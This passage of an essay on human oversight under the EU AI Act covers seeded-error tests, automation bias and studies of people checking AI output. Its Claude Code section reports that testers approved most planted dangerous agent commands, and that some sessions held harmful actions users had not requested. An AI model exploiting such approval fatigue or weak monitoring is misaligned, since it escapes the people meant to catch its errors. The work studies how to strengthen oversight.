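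Some checklists already ask for measurements. In May 2026, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, published its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. The checklist asks institutions whether they track how often overseers detect errors, whether they regularly insert artificial anomalies and record how accurately and quickly staff respond, and whether they test staff without the system's help. It also asks about a maximum workload per shift. The checklist is for self-assessment, and the EDPS states that it is not a formal compliance tool, so an institution that never inserts anomalies does not breach any requirement.

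The EDPS list also suggests tracking how often people override the system. Overrides are easy to count, but the rate is hard to interpret, because an overseer who rejects one output in ten at random looks more attentive by this measure than one who rejects only the two in a hundred that are wrong. The error detection rate is more informative, but the hospital has to know which outputs were wrong to calculate it.

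### How a test would run

For the haemorrhage tool, the tester would first collect scans for which later scans or a panel of specialists have settled whether there was a bleed. The set needs enough cases in which the tool was wrong, both missed bleeds and false alarms, and plenty in which it was right, since otherwise a radiologist could pass by distrusting every result.

Radiologists like those who will use the tool would then read the scans at the pace the hospital expects, with the usual screen and interruptions. Each would read the set once with the tool and once without it, several weeks apart so that they forget the cases. The tester would also run the tool alone on the same scans. The report should compare misses, false alarms and reading times for the radiologists alone, the tool alone and the two together, and show separately how the radiologists did on the scans the tool got wrong.

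Requiring proof that person and system work together has precedents in other fields. Nuclear regulators look for similar evidence when they validate control rooms, and US law has made aviation regulators revisit their assumptions about how fast pilots respond. The two closest models for AI oversight come from radiology and airport security.

### Reading with and without the machine

Radiologists call a comparison of this kind a *reader study*. In 2018 the FDA authorised OsteoDetect, software that marks wrist fractures on X-rays, based partly on a study in which 24 clinicians read 200 cases with and without it. The area under the curve was 0.889 with the software and 0.840 without it. This is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen case with a fracture as more suspicious than a randomly chosen case without one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

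In *Detection of Breast Cancer with Mammography* (Rodríguez-Ruiz et al., 2019), 14 radiologists read 240 mammograms, 100 of which showed cancer. The radiologists found 86% of the cancers with AI support and 83% without it, and raised no more false alarms when they had the support.

For software like OsteoDetect, the FDA's classification rule requires results showing that readers detect or diagnose better with the software. This is a joint performance standard that the provider must meet before sale. Haemorrhage tools that only reorder the work list fall under another rule, which requires evidence of effective triage, such as urgent scans reaching a radiologist sooner. That rule does not expressly require a test of whether radiologists overlook bleeds on scans the tool leaves unmarked.

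Even a successful reader study may not show that oversight works. Suppose radiologists find 90 of 100 bleeds without a tool, including four of the five that the tool would miss. With the tool they find 95, but only two of those five. Patients benefit from the overall improvement, but the radiologists now catch half as many of the tool's misses, and catching those is the job that an oversight rule gives them. A regulator would see this only if it required separate figures for the cases the tool got wrong.

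### Fictional threats in real luggage

Airport security tests screeners during their ordinary work. With *threat image projection*, the X-ray machine occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the machine shows that the threat was fake and removes it so the screener can check the real bag. If the screener lets it pass, the machine reports the miss. Managers can then compare screeners, and each screener gets immediate feedback, which normal work almost never provides because real bombs are rare.

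EU aviation security rules require screeners to do at least six hours of classroom or computer-based training every six months. Working with threat image projection can count as training instead, if screeners spend at least a third of their working time on machines that have it and a library of at least 6,000 images. The rules also bind employers on working conditions. When bags arrive without a break, screeners should not normally watch the images for more than 20 minutes at a time, and must then stop for at least ten minutes.

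A hospital could handle its seeded errors in the same way, with the software revealing each inserted scan after the radiologist signs the report. Reading the scan takes a few minutes and cannot harm the patient, whose treatment ended long ago. A bank could do the same with an invented loan applicant. The EDPS accepts inserted anomalies only if they neither affect real people nor impair the overseers' work, and it seems possible to meet both conditions here if the seeds are few.

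Threat image projection tests only the screener at the monitor. To test the whole checkpoint, governments send undercover staff through with mock weapons. In 2015 ABC News reported that such teams had got past US airport security in 67 of 70 attempts. The equivalent for AI would be to plant an error and follow it to the end of the process. If a radiologist noticed a bleed the AI had failed to mark but could not reach the ward, the radiologist would pass a test at the screen, but a real patient would still go untreated.

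### How many errors does a test need?

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether an overseer catches at least 90% of the system's errors. If the true rate were exactly 90%, the chance of catching 29 independent errors in a row would be 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. An overseer who catches all 29 has therefore shown a rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. To show a rate of at least 99% with the same confidence, the overseer must catch 299 errors in a row, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. If the overseer misses any, the test needs many more errors.

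| Errors missed in the test | Errors needed to show at least 90% | Errors needed to show at least 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 |

Waiting for natural errors takes far longer. If the system errs in 1% of cases, 29 errors take about 2,900 cases to appear, and 299 take about 29,900. A radiologist who reads 60 scans a day would need 48 working days to encounter 29 errors and about 500 to encounter 299. The hospital would also have to recheck every scan to find the wrong results, since the errors nobody noticed matter most. Seeded errors remove the need for rechecking, and the tester can present them as often as necessary.

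But frequent errors also change how people look for them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. A test session in which half the outputs are wrong could therefore make oversight look much better than it is. A tester can use a realistic error rate and wait for enough errors to appear, or use a high rate and treat the result as an upper limit on the share of errors people will catch.

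Short tests are also unfair to good overseers. A radiologist who really catches 95% of the tool's errors has only a 23% chance of passing a test that requires catching 29 out of 29. Lengthening the test to 61 errors and allowing the radiologist to miss two raises the chance of passing to 41%, so most such radiologists would still fail even though they meet the standard. A regulator that used these tests to license individuals would turn away many competent people.

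Testing the arrangement as a whole, by pooling the errors of all the radiologists who use the tool, makes more sense. The result is an average, which can hide large differences between radiologists. If nine radiologists catch everything and the tenth catches nothing, the average is 90%. The errors must also be independent. Ten radiologists who read the same 29 scans produce 290 readings, but if they all miss the same faint bleed, it counts as ten misses with a single cause.

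### The cost of testing

Suppose ten radiologists each read 300 scans twice, at five minutes per scan. That is 500 hours of reading, or €75,000 at €150 an hour, excluding the cost of the scans and the analysis. A provider with 200 hospital customers could recover this by charging each one €375, while a small firm with three customers would have to charge each one €25,000. Langer and colleagues worry that uncertainty about compliance already burdens small firms most, and some of these firms may drop useful products.

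Model updates add to the cost of testing, but the provider could limit that cost by first running the stored scans through the new model. If the new model misses fewer bleeds, and those it does miss are all of a kind that radiologists caught before, there is little reason to repeat the part of the test with radiologists. If it misses a new kind of bleed, the provider should test radiologists on that kind.

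Green answers the cost objection by putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes human oversight as the safeguard. A provider that finds the test too expensive can make the system safe in some other way, or stop claiming that a person will catch its errors. This argument is persuasive for a tool that can kill patients. For software that sorts job applications at a firm with 30 employees, a short trial with a few dozen seeded errors is probably as much as a law can reasonably require.

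### From the laboratory to the ward

A test with ten specialists at a university hospital is weak evidence of how well a tired resident elsewhere will use the same system at four in the morning. The FDA approved the first computer-aided detection system for mammograms in 1998, and most US clinics came to use the technology. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) compared over 600,000 mammograms read by 271 radiologists in ordinary practice. The radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it. The software was older and weaker than current AI, and the women in the two groups were not the same, but the expected benefit still did not appear.

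The way people use a system can also change over time. Green cites evidence that judges' use of risk scores shifted in the years after courts adopted them. One test before sale is therefore not enough, however well the provider designs it.

The provider and the hospitals should divide the work. The provider runs the large study once, covering several types of hospital, and states the conditions under which oversight succeeded. Each hospital then runs a small check with its own staff and continues to seed a few errors each month. About thirty seeded errors are too few to prove a high detection rate, but they will reveal a serious failure, such as a hospital's radiologists missing 15 of 30.

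### Passing the test without doing the job

Performance standards have failed before. The Regulatory Review reports that Volkswagen evaded US emissions limits for seven years, and that early air bags passed a test with dummies the size of an average man but endangered children and smaller adults. An oversight test could fail in similar ways. A hospital could roster its best radiologists on the test day. A provider could choose large, obvious bleeds as the seeded errors, and radiologists who had practised on those might pass while still missing faint ones. Radiologists may also learn to recognise the inserted scans, for example if the scans all come from an unfamiliar make of scanner.

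The regulator can make this harder by keeping its own bank of cases, replacing them regularly and testing randomly chosen staff. It can also specify the mix, so that small bleeds and unusual patients appear as often as they do in practice. Test cases planted unannounced in routine work are the best protection, because staff can prepare for them only by reading every scan properly.

If results on seeded errors affect overseers' pay or jobs, overseers may start hunting for those errors and override correct outputs to be safe. A test that also counts wrong overrides discourages this. Employers could also agree to use the results to change workloads and screens before using them to judge individuals.

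### When nobody knows the right answer

Testing an overseer with seeded errors requires agreement on what counts as an error, and for some decisions people disagree. In the earlier hiring example, selection rates of 30% for women and 40% for men give a ratio of 75%, below the provider's own threshold of 80%. The overseer could still judge the selection fair, and a tester cannot mark her approval as a missed error. Langer and colleagues note that there are several definitions of fairness and that no decision can satisfy them all at once. Laux and Ruschemeier add that court proceedings have no right answer outside the procedure, since the only way to assess a judgment is through another legal procedure.

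This objection is correct, but it applies to fewer cases than it seems to, because many unfair decisions begin with a factual mistake. Gaube and colleagues describe a system that transcribes recorded job interviews and scores the applicants. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and this can lower their scores. A tester could insert an interview in which the applicant says "I managed a team of twelve" and the transcript omits it. The tester could then check whether the hiring manager notices the omission, even if there is no clear answer about whether the final list is fair.

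Where no such fact exists, a tester can still check whether the overseer opened the file, saw that the ratio was below the threshold, and gave a reason that relates to the case. With 1,000 applicants of each sex instead of ten, the same rates would be very unlikely to arise by chance, and failing to look into them would be harder to excuse. But this test shows only that the overseer considered the question. A joint performance standard therefore has to be weaker for such decisions, and a law that relies on overseers to protect fundamental rights also needs another safeguard, such as an appeal.

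### Proof of automation bias in court

Test results would also help courts, which can learn little about automation bias from one missed bleed. Suppose radiologists miss 10% of small bleeds when working alone and 18% when the tool has failed to mark them. Of every 18 misses with the tool, about ten would have happened anyway, assuming that a missing mark never helps anyone find a bleed. The probability that automation bias caused a particular miss is therefore 8 in 18, or 44%. English and American civil courts ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, so they would reject the claim that automation bias caused the miss if that figure were the only evidence. The figure would pass 50% only if the tool more than doubled the miss rate.

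The same numbers are strong evidence against the arrangement as a whole. A regulator can see that misses have risen by four-fifths without knowing which patients were harmed by over-reliance. This supports enforcing oversight rules by testing groups of decisions rather than waiting for a lawsuit over a single one.

Without such tests, the parties would depend on expert witnesses. Laux and Ruschemeier consider whether a standard psychological test for automation bias could help, like the Implicit Association Test, which is meant to reveal unconscious prejudice. But psychologists still dispute how well that test predicts behaviour. Automation bias is also mainly a matter of attention, so a questionnaire-like test may not capture it. The EU's Court of Justice is reluctant to establish facts itself. In earlier cases with uncertain science, it considered the experts' credentials and whether they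 worked for public or private institutions. Testimony from a provider's own psychologist may therefore carry less weight than a university psychologist's.

### Writing the state of research into the standards

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the harmonised standards under the AI Act refer to the current state of research on automation bias, and ideally on human-AI interaction in general. EU and national regulations often use similar clauses for technology, so that the required level of safety rises as engineers learn more. Under such a clause, a provider could not keep relying on warning messages after studies had shown that they don't work. Laux and Ruschemeier would also like the duty to extend to deployers. The clause could also cover biases that the Act does not name, such as distrust of algorithms.

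They call testing each oversight arrangement a possible "gold standard" but expect little support for imposing it on every high-risk system. Their cheaper alternative is a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. Either version would improve on the present text, but the research sometimes conflicts, and a small provider can hardly be expected to settle disputes between psychologists. Under a state-of-research clause, firms would know where to look but not how many errors an overseer may miss.

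### What the European standards may require

CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies, are writing the harmonised standards. Human oversight was originally meant to share a standard with logging and transparency, and a December 2025 guide by AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, still describes it that way. The draft in CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that by May 2026 the first part covered only logging. Oversight now has its own part, prEN 18229-3. The German standards institute published the English draft of it on 7 August 2026, and the public could comment until 7 October.

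DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) sets out the draft's contents, which follow Article 14 but go beyond it in several places. The draft has clauses on how much time people have to react, on overload, and on what to do when real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. It distinguishes continuous monitoring from intervention after an alert and from review after the event. It also limits the risk that a provider may leave to the deployer's measures, which could stop providers from relying on the manual to address every problem. For remote biometric identification, the draft covers technical means of blocking unreviewed results and ways to keep reviewers independent of each other.

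One clause of the standard covers awareness of automation bias, and a separate one covers "Testing for automation bias". If the testing clause is kept and is binding, providers who follow the standard will have to look for the bias as well as warn about it. But the two clauses together take up less than a page, which leaves little room for sample sizes, error rates or a pass mark. The standard is also meant for every sector, and BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so hospitals that only use a tool are not its main audience.

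In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to finish the standards by the end of 2026, including a small group of experts to complete six of the most delayed drafts. Comments on the oversight draft closed only in October 2026, which left less than three months to deal with them and publish. After publication, a provider who follows a standard is presumed to comply only once the EU's Official Journal cites that standard. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) still lists even the quality-management standard, which is further ahead, as not harmonised.

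Work on ISO/IEC 42105, the international standard on the subject, began in August 2023. A draft opened for public comment in November 2025, and DIN's *Information technology* (2025) gives 16 February 2026 as the closing date. The standard's title includes the word "guidance", so it will probably recommend practices rather than set requirements that an auditor could certify. Following it gives no presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

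Expert committees are currently the most likely to decide how many of a tool's errors a radiologist may overlook, though the decision is as much political as technical. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that industry interests may capture such committees. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

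## Can people detect and correct the errors of AI systems?

Setting a limit on how many errors an overseer may miss requires knowing how many errors people usually miss. In experiments, people catch some of an AI system's errors but seldom most of them. They do worst when errors are rare and the work is repetitive, and best when they have information about the case that the system lacks. They also overrule correct outputs, and when the system is accurate, this can do more harm than they prevent by catching errors.

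### Watching for rare failures

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators missed more signs of German submarines the longer they watched their screens. Because the operators had extensive training and strong reasons to try hard, the Royal Air Force asked for an investigation. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch for occasional double jumps by a pointer that otherwise moved round a dial in small steps. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. In later experiments, at least half of the total loss usually came within the first 15 minutes.

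In some experiments, however, people watched between six and 36 sources at once for several hours and their detection rate hardly fell, though they missed signals throughout. The detection rate of an overseer with a varied and demanding task may therefore fall less than that of Mackworth's volunteers did.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people steer and manage fuel by hand in a computer flight simulation while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions. The participants had to catch the malfunctions it missed. The routine's reliability was constant for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. People detected substantially fewer failures when the reliability was constant. They detected failures well when monitoring was their only task. Hospitals want tools that are equally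 reliable every day, and radiologists have other work to do, so radiologists face both of the conditions under which participants missed more failures.

According to Aviation Today (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students use a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. The aid failed to announce some events that the instruments showed clearly. Students with the aid responded to 59% of those events, while students who had only the instruments responded to 97%. The aid also gave some wrong instructions, which the instruments contradicted, and students followed about 65% of them.

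Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found the same failures in experts as in beginners, and in teams as well as individuals, so the failures are not limited to students in a basic simulator.

### Approving what an AI agent does

A person who supervises an AI agent has a similar job. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. But most commands are harmless, so even an attentive user would approve nearly all of them.

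Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier, which Anthropic offers as a replacement for the requests, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

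The testers would have added little as a second check, since they refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Together, the classifier and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

Anthropic sells the product and used the result to justify making the classifier the default. The testers also had nothing at stake, so they may have checked less carefully than a developer whose own database was at risk. But Anthropic found a similar difference in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users choose which mode to work in, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and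 the classifier blocked in the experiment, so it is unclear which made better decisions overall.

Many users no longer review each command. By Anthropic's count, 62% have turned off permission requests at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem "approval fatigue".

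The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents to them. They may reject a plan because it is wrong or just because they want something else. But users see plans far less often than permission requests, and a plan concerns the user's goals, which the user knows better than the agent does.

Scientists who work with AI agents catch some of the agents' errors. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a human supervised a lead agent and several sub-agents through three X-ray experiments. The human detected 12% of the sub-agents' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26% in the third. In one case, the human noticed that the measurements lay on a grid of 0.05 mm, although the minimum step was 0.01 mm. In another, the human saw that the measurements had shifted towards one structure in the sample and away from another. A person has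 to know the purpose of the experiment to notice either problem.

Once a problem was clear, the human almost always left the repair to the agents. The agents also caught many of each other's mistakes. In the second experiment, 8% of all corrections came from errors the human caught, 25% from others' errors that the lead agent caught, and 42% from others' errors that the sub-agents caught.

### Reviewing one case at a time

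Most oversight laws concern a different task, in which a person reviews a case and the system's recommendation, then decides. Green and Chen tested this in 2019 in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, using participants recruited online. They asked 1,156 participants to estimate how likely defendants were to miss their trial or be arrested again before it, and 732 to estimate how likely borrowers were to default. Each participant judged 40 real people whose outcomes the researchers knew. Only some of the participants saw an algorithm's estimate.

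Each estimate scored 1 minus the square of its distance from the truth, so scores ranged from 0 to 1. If a defendant turned up and stayed out of trouble, an estimate of 0% risk scored 1, 50% scored 0.75 and 100% scored 0. When judging defendants, participants, including those who never saw the algorithm's estimate, scored 0.768 on average, while the algorithm scored 0.803. Four of the five ways of presenting the algorithm's estimate made people more accurate than they were without it. But participants could not tell how accurate they or the algorithm were, did not rely on it less when it performed worse, and responded to it in racially biased ways.

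Neither score is impressive. About 32% of the defendants in the sample missed their trial or were arrested again, so a participant who entered 30% for everyone would have scored about 0.78, more than the participants' average. The task was very hard, and race and gender were the only facts the participants had about a defendant that the algorithm had not used. Green and Chen also warn that judges and loan officers may behave differently from lay people.

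In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. They saw each scan with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had deliberately made some of these ratings wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
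| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The study had no group without suggestions, so it doesn't show how many of these scans the radiologists would have misjudged anyway.

People can also trust a system too little. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants saw a model's predictions and then decided whether statements were truthful or deceptive. When the model was right 90% of the time, participants were right only 76% of the time. They would have done much better by accepting every prediction, but they wrongly rejected confident accusations of lying. With a much weaker model, they were right 57% of the time, which was not significantly better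 than the model alone.

### Errors fixed and correct outputs spoiled

An overseer can accept a wrong output (a miss) or overturn a correct one (a false alarm). Psychologists analyse these mistakes with *signal detection theory*. In this theory, how often she makes each mistake depends on her *sensitivity*, meaning how well she can tell wrong outputs from correct ones, and her *criterion*, meaning how much evidence she needs before she overturns an output. If she lowers her criterion, she catches more errors but also overturns more correct outputs, and her sensitivity stays the same.

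Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. A human overseer corrects half of the errors but wrongly overturns 5% of the 980 correct outputs, which introduces 49 new errors. Together with the 10 errors she missed, that makes 59, compared with 20 if she had not reviewed the outputs.

If the two kinds of error are equally harmful, this overseer does more harm than good. She breaks even if an uncaught error does 4.9 times as much harm as a spoiled output. For the haemorrhage tool, the ratio is much higher. If a missed bleed does €50,000 of harm and each false alarm leads to an unnecessary second scan costing €300, she prevents €500,000 of harm at a cost of €14,700. But if she reviews an AI system's choice between two equally expensive repairs to a machine, and the wrong repair costs the same whether she or the system chose it, the firm would do better without her.

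Let *p* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *h* the share of errors the overseer catches and *f* the share of correct outputs the overseer overturns. Oversight does more good than harm only if an uncaught error is more than (1 − *p*)*f* ÷ (*ph*) times as harmful as overturning a correct output. In the next table, the system improves while *h* stays at 50% and *f* at 5%.

| Wrong outputs per 1,000 | Errors fixed | Correct outputs spoiled | Total errors with the overseer | Cost ratio at which she breaks even |
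|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 45 | 95 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 10 | 49 | 59 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | about 50 | about 52 | about 20 |
| 1 | 0.5 | about 50 | about 50 | about 100 |

A person checking an AI system's output slightly reduces the number of errors if the system is poor, but causes nearly all of the remaining errors if it is very good.

In practice, an overseer who overturned 5% of correct outputs would probably overturn a smaller share as errors became rarer. The National Academies report that in many vigilance experiments people became less willing to report a signal during a session, perhaps because they had learned how rare signals were. Their ability to tell signals from other events did not fall. It is sensible to become more reluctant when errors are rare. If 2% of outputs are wrong, and overturning a correct output is as harmful as accepting a wrong one, an overseer should overturn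 an output only when what she sees is at least 49 times as likely if the output is wrong as if it is correct. If 0.2% are wrong, it should be at least 499 times as likely.

The overseer in the example would also catch fewer errors under a stricter criterion. Suppose she keeps the same sensitivity but overturns only 1% of correct outputs. Under the theory's usual assumptions (bell curves of equal width), she would catch about 25% of the errors, so she would fix 5 errors and spoil 10 correct outputs. If she overturned only 0.1% of correct outputs, she would catch about 7% of the errors, fixing about 1.5 and spoiling 1 correct output. Only this last of the three versions reduces the total number of errors, but she would fail any test based only on the share of errors caught.

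A law that requires overseers to catch errors but doesn't count the correct outputs they overturn therefore pushes them towards a low criterion. A low criterion is appropriate for missed bleeds but not for many routine decisions. The deployer can reduce the damage by letting the overseer refer outputs to a colleague instead of overturning them. In the first version of the example, the colleague would examine 59 outputs, 10 of them wrong, and could spend far longer on each than someone reviewing all 1,000.

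### When people and AI do better together

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI did separately and together. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

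The average hides a large difference between tasks. Where people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either, by 0.46 standard deviations over the people. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI, by 0.54. Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate this:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
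| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The participants knew enough about birds to recognise many of the AI's mistakes. With the hotel reviews, they did little better than chance, so they could hardly tell the AI's mistakes from its correct answers.

If this pattern still holds, better AI makes it harder for people to add anything, because more tasks come to resemble the hotel reviews. AI has improved greatly since June 2023. However, the results varied widely between experiments, for reasons Vaccaro and colleagues could only partly explain. They also point out that researchers may have chosen tasks unlike the ones organisations use AI for.

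*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines the same 74 papers and draws a less pessimistic conclusion. In most of the experiments, participants never found out whether their decisions had been right, so they could not learn in which cases the AI was unreliable. Human–AI combinations did relatively better in the studies where participants did find out.

Many real overseers learn the outcomes of only some of their decisions. A judge who releases a defendant will hear if the defendant fails to appear, but one who orders detention never learns whether the defendant would have come. The Minneapolis Fed notes that lenders have the same problem with applicants they refuse, and that this may push decision-makers to be too harsh. Someone who oversees an algorithm this way gets feedback on only one of the two kinds of mistake she can make, however many years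 she does the job.

People and AI can also make up for each other's mistakes if those mistakes differ. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than groups of only humans or only AI systems. But the researchers combined separate diagnoses by calculation, so no doctor had to decide whether to overrule the AI. The study shows that doctors get some diagnoses right that AI gets wrong, but not that they would still do so after seeing the AI's diagnosis.

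### Social workers with a score

The best evidence that professionals can add something in practice comes from child protection. Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2025) ran a randomised trial (N = 4,681) with an American agency that has to choose within minutes which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Teams of about five social workers made the choice. For a random set of families, they could consult an algorithm that used past welfare records to score a child's risk of removal into foster care from 1 to 20.

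When the teams had the score, 21% fewer children later went to hospital with injuries, although the teams investigated no more families than before. They did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Grimon and Mills infer from the teams' discussion notes that the score saved the teams from searching through old records, so they could concentrate on what had changed in the family and on the new allegation, which the algorithm had no access to.

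The agency could not legally let the algorithm decide alone, so the trial had no algorithm-only group. Grimon and Mills estimate that the algorithm alone would have done worse than the teams with the score. That estimate depends on their statistical assumptions, whereas the finding that injuries fell comes directly from comparing randomly assigned groups.

Social workers also coped well when a similar tool malfunctioned. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had caused the tool to display some wrong risk scores. Call workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong. The tool had miscalculated families' histories, but the workers could still see the correct histories in their own records. They seem to have rejected wrong scores case by case without realising that the tool was broken. The paper suggests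 that they might have discovered the fault if the tool had shown them more about its inputs.

The two child-protection studies support laws that give overseers independent information about the case and enough authority to act on it, but they offer little support for laws that show a person a score and require her to notice when it is wrong. A loan officer who has an applicant's score but no payslip is in a much worse position to notice an error than the workers in those studies.

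### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence from medicine comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other group, according to Lund University, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk, sent it to one or two radiologists depending on the score, and marked suspicious areas for them.

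In the trial's earlier results, summarised by ecancer, AI-supported screening cut radiologists' reading workload by 44% and found 29% more cancers, without more false positives. Some of the extra cancers could be harmless, so the researchers also counted interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (2026), the trial's final paper, defines these as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

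The AI group had roughly 82 interval cancers and the other group 93, with about 53,000 women in each. Chance could easily explain a difference of 11, so the trial does not prove that AI reduces interval cancers. The trial was designed to show that the AI arrangement was no worse, and it did.

The trial provides very strong evidence that radiologists and an AI system work well together. It provides much weaker evidence about whether the radiologists caught the AI's errors, because it had no group in which the AI read alone. The radiologists may have caught many of the AI's misses, or the AI may have missed very little.

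The Swedish trial also divided the work differently from most experiments. In over 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three of the experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their average gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In the trial, the AI selected which mammograms a second radiologist would read, so radiologists spent more of their time on the mammograms it scored as higher risk. This is efficient as long as the AI's low scores are reliable. If it gives a cancer a low score, only one radiologist reads the mammogram, and that radiologist may know about the low score.

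### Judging whether a system is fair

The AI Act also relies on overseers to protect fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers can do this. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. The professionals followed about 55% of the recommendations from each. According to the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025), the fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not eliminate it, so changing the system prevented some of the bias that human oversight had not.

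An American experiment found a similar effect with race. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose between job candidates for 16 occupations, some with recommendations from a simulated AI that favored one racial group. Participants chose candidates of each group at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral AI. When the AI was biased, they chose the group it favored up to 90% of the time.

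These participants could have missed the discrimination even if they were careful. An individual recommendation seldom looks discriminatory, because there is usually some reason to prefer either candidate. The pattern appears only across many decisions. In the earlier hiring example, where 40% of men and 30% of women were selected, a statistician would need about 350 applicants of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Gaube and colleagues therefore treat a system's fairness towards different groups as something to monitor over days or weeks with data from many decisions.

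Some of the evidence from child protection is more encouraging. Without the score, teams investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children. With it, they investigated fewer Black children with low scores, and Grimon and Mills found no clear increase in harm to these children. They also estimate that the teams prevented the algorithm from directing too many investigations at Hispanic and low-income families. But that estimate relies on a simulation of what the algorithm would have done alone, and only 4% of the children in the trial were Black.

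These experiments test whether overseers notice or counteract a known bias. The law sometimes requires overseers to judge what is fair when reasonable people disagree, a harder task that these experiments do not test.

### Tasks that researchers have barely tested

Case review has by far the most evidence, but much of it comes from inaccurate systems. The AI in the bird and hotel tasks was wrong 27% of the time, while the three haemorrhage tools missed a bleed in only one or two of every hundred scans. In the luggage-style search experiment described earlier, people missed far more targets when targets were rare. Published detection rates may therefore overstate how well people catch the errors of accurate systems. Many of the participants were also lay people who saw only what the algorithm had seen, so the rates may understate how well professionals who know their cases detect errors.

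Researchers have studied continuous monitoring for decades, mostly with simple displays and simulated cockpits, but they have only just begun to study people who monitor AI agents. Anthropic's testers each faced one dangerous command in one session, and the X-ray study covers three experiments. Neither study followed someone who supervises several agents all day for months, although employers are already creating such jobs.

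There is even less evidence on whether people notice that a system has deteriorated. The child-welfare workers who rejected wrong scores apparently did not realise that the tool was faulty but, unlike a safety officer, they were not looking for faults.

None of the AI studies in this section required anyone to take control within seconds. An appeal can often reverse a wrongly accepted loan refusal a month later, but a driver cannot undo a crash. Results from case review, good or bad, do not show whether people can take control that quickly. Researchers have studied emergency takeover mainly in pilots, plant operators and drivers.

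## Do better interfaces, training and accountability improve oversight?

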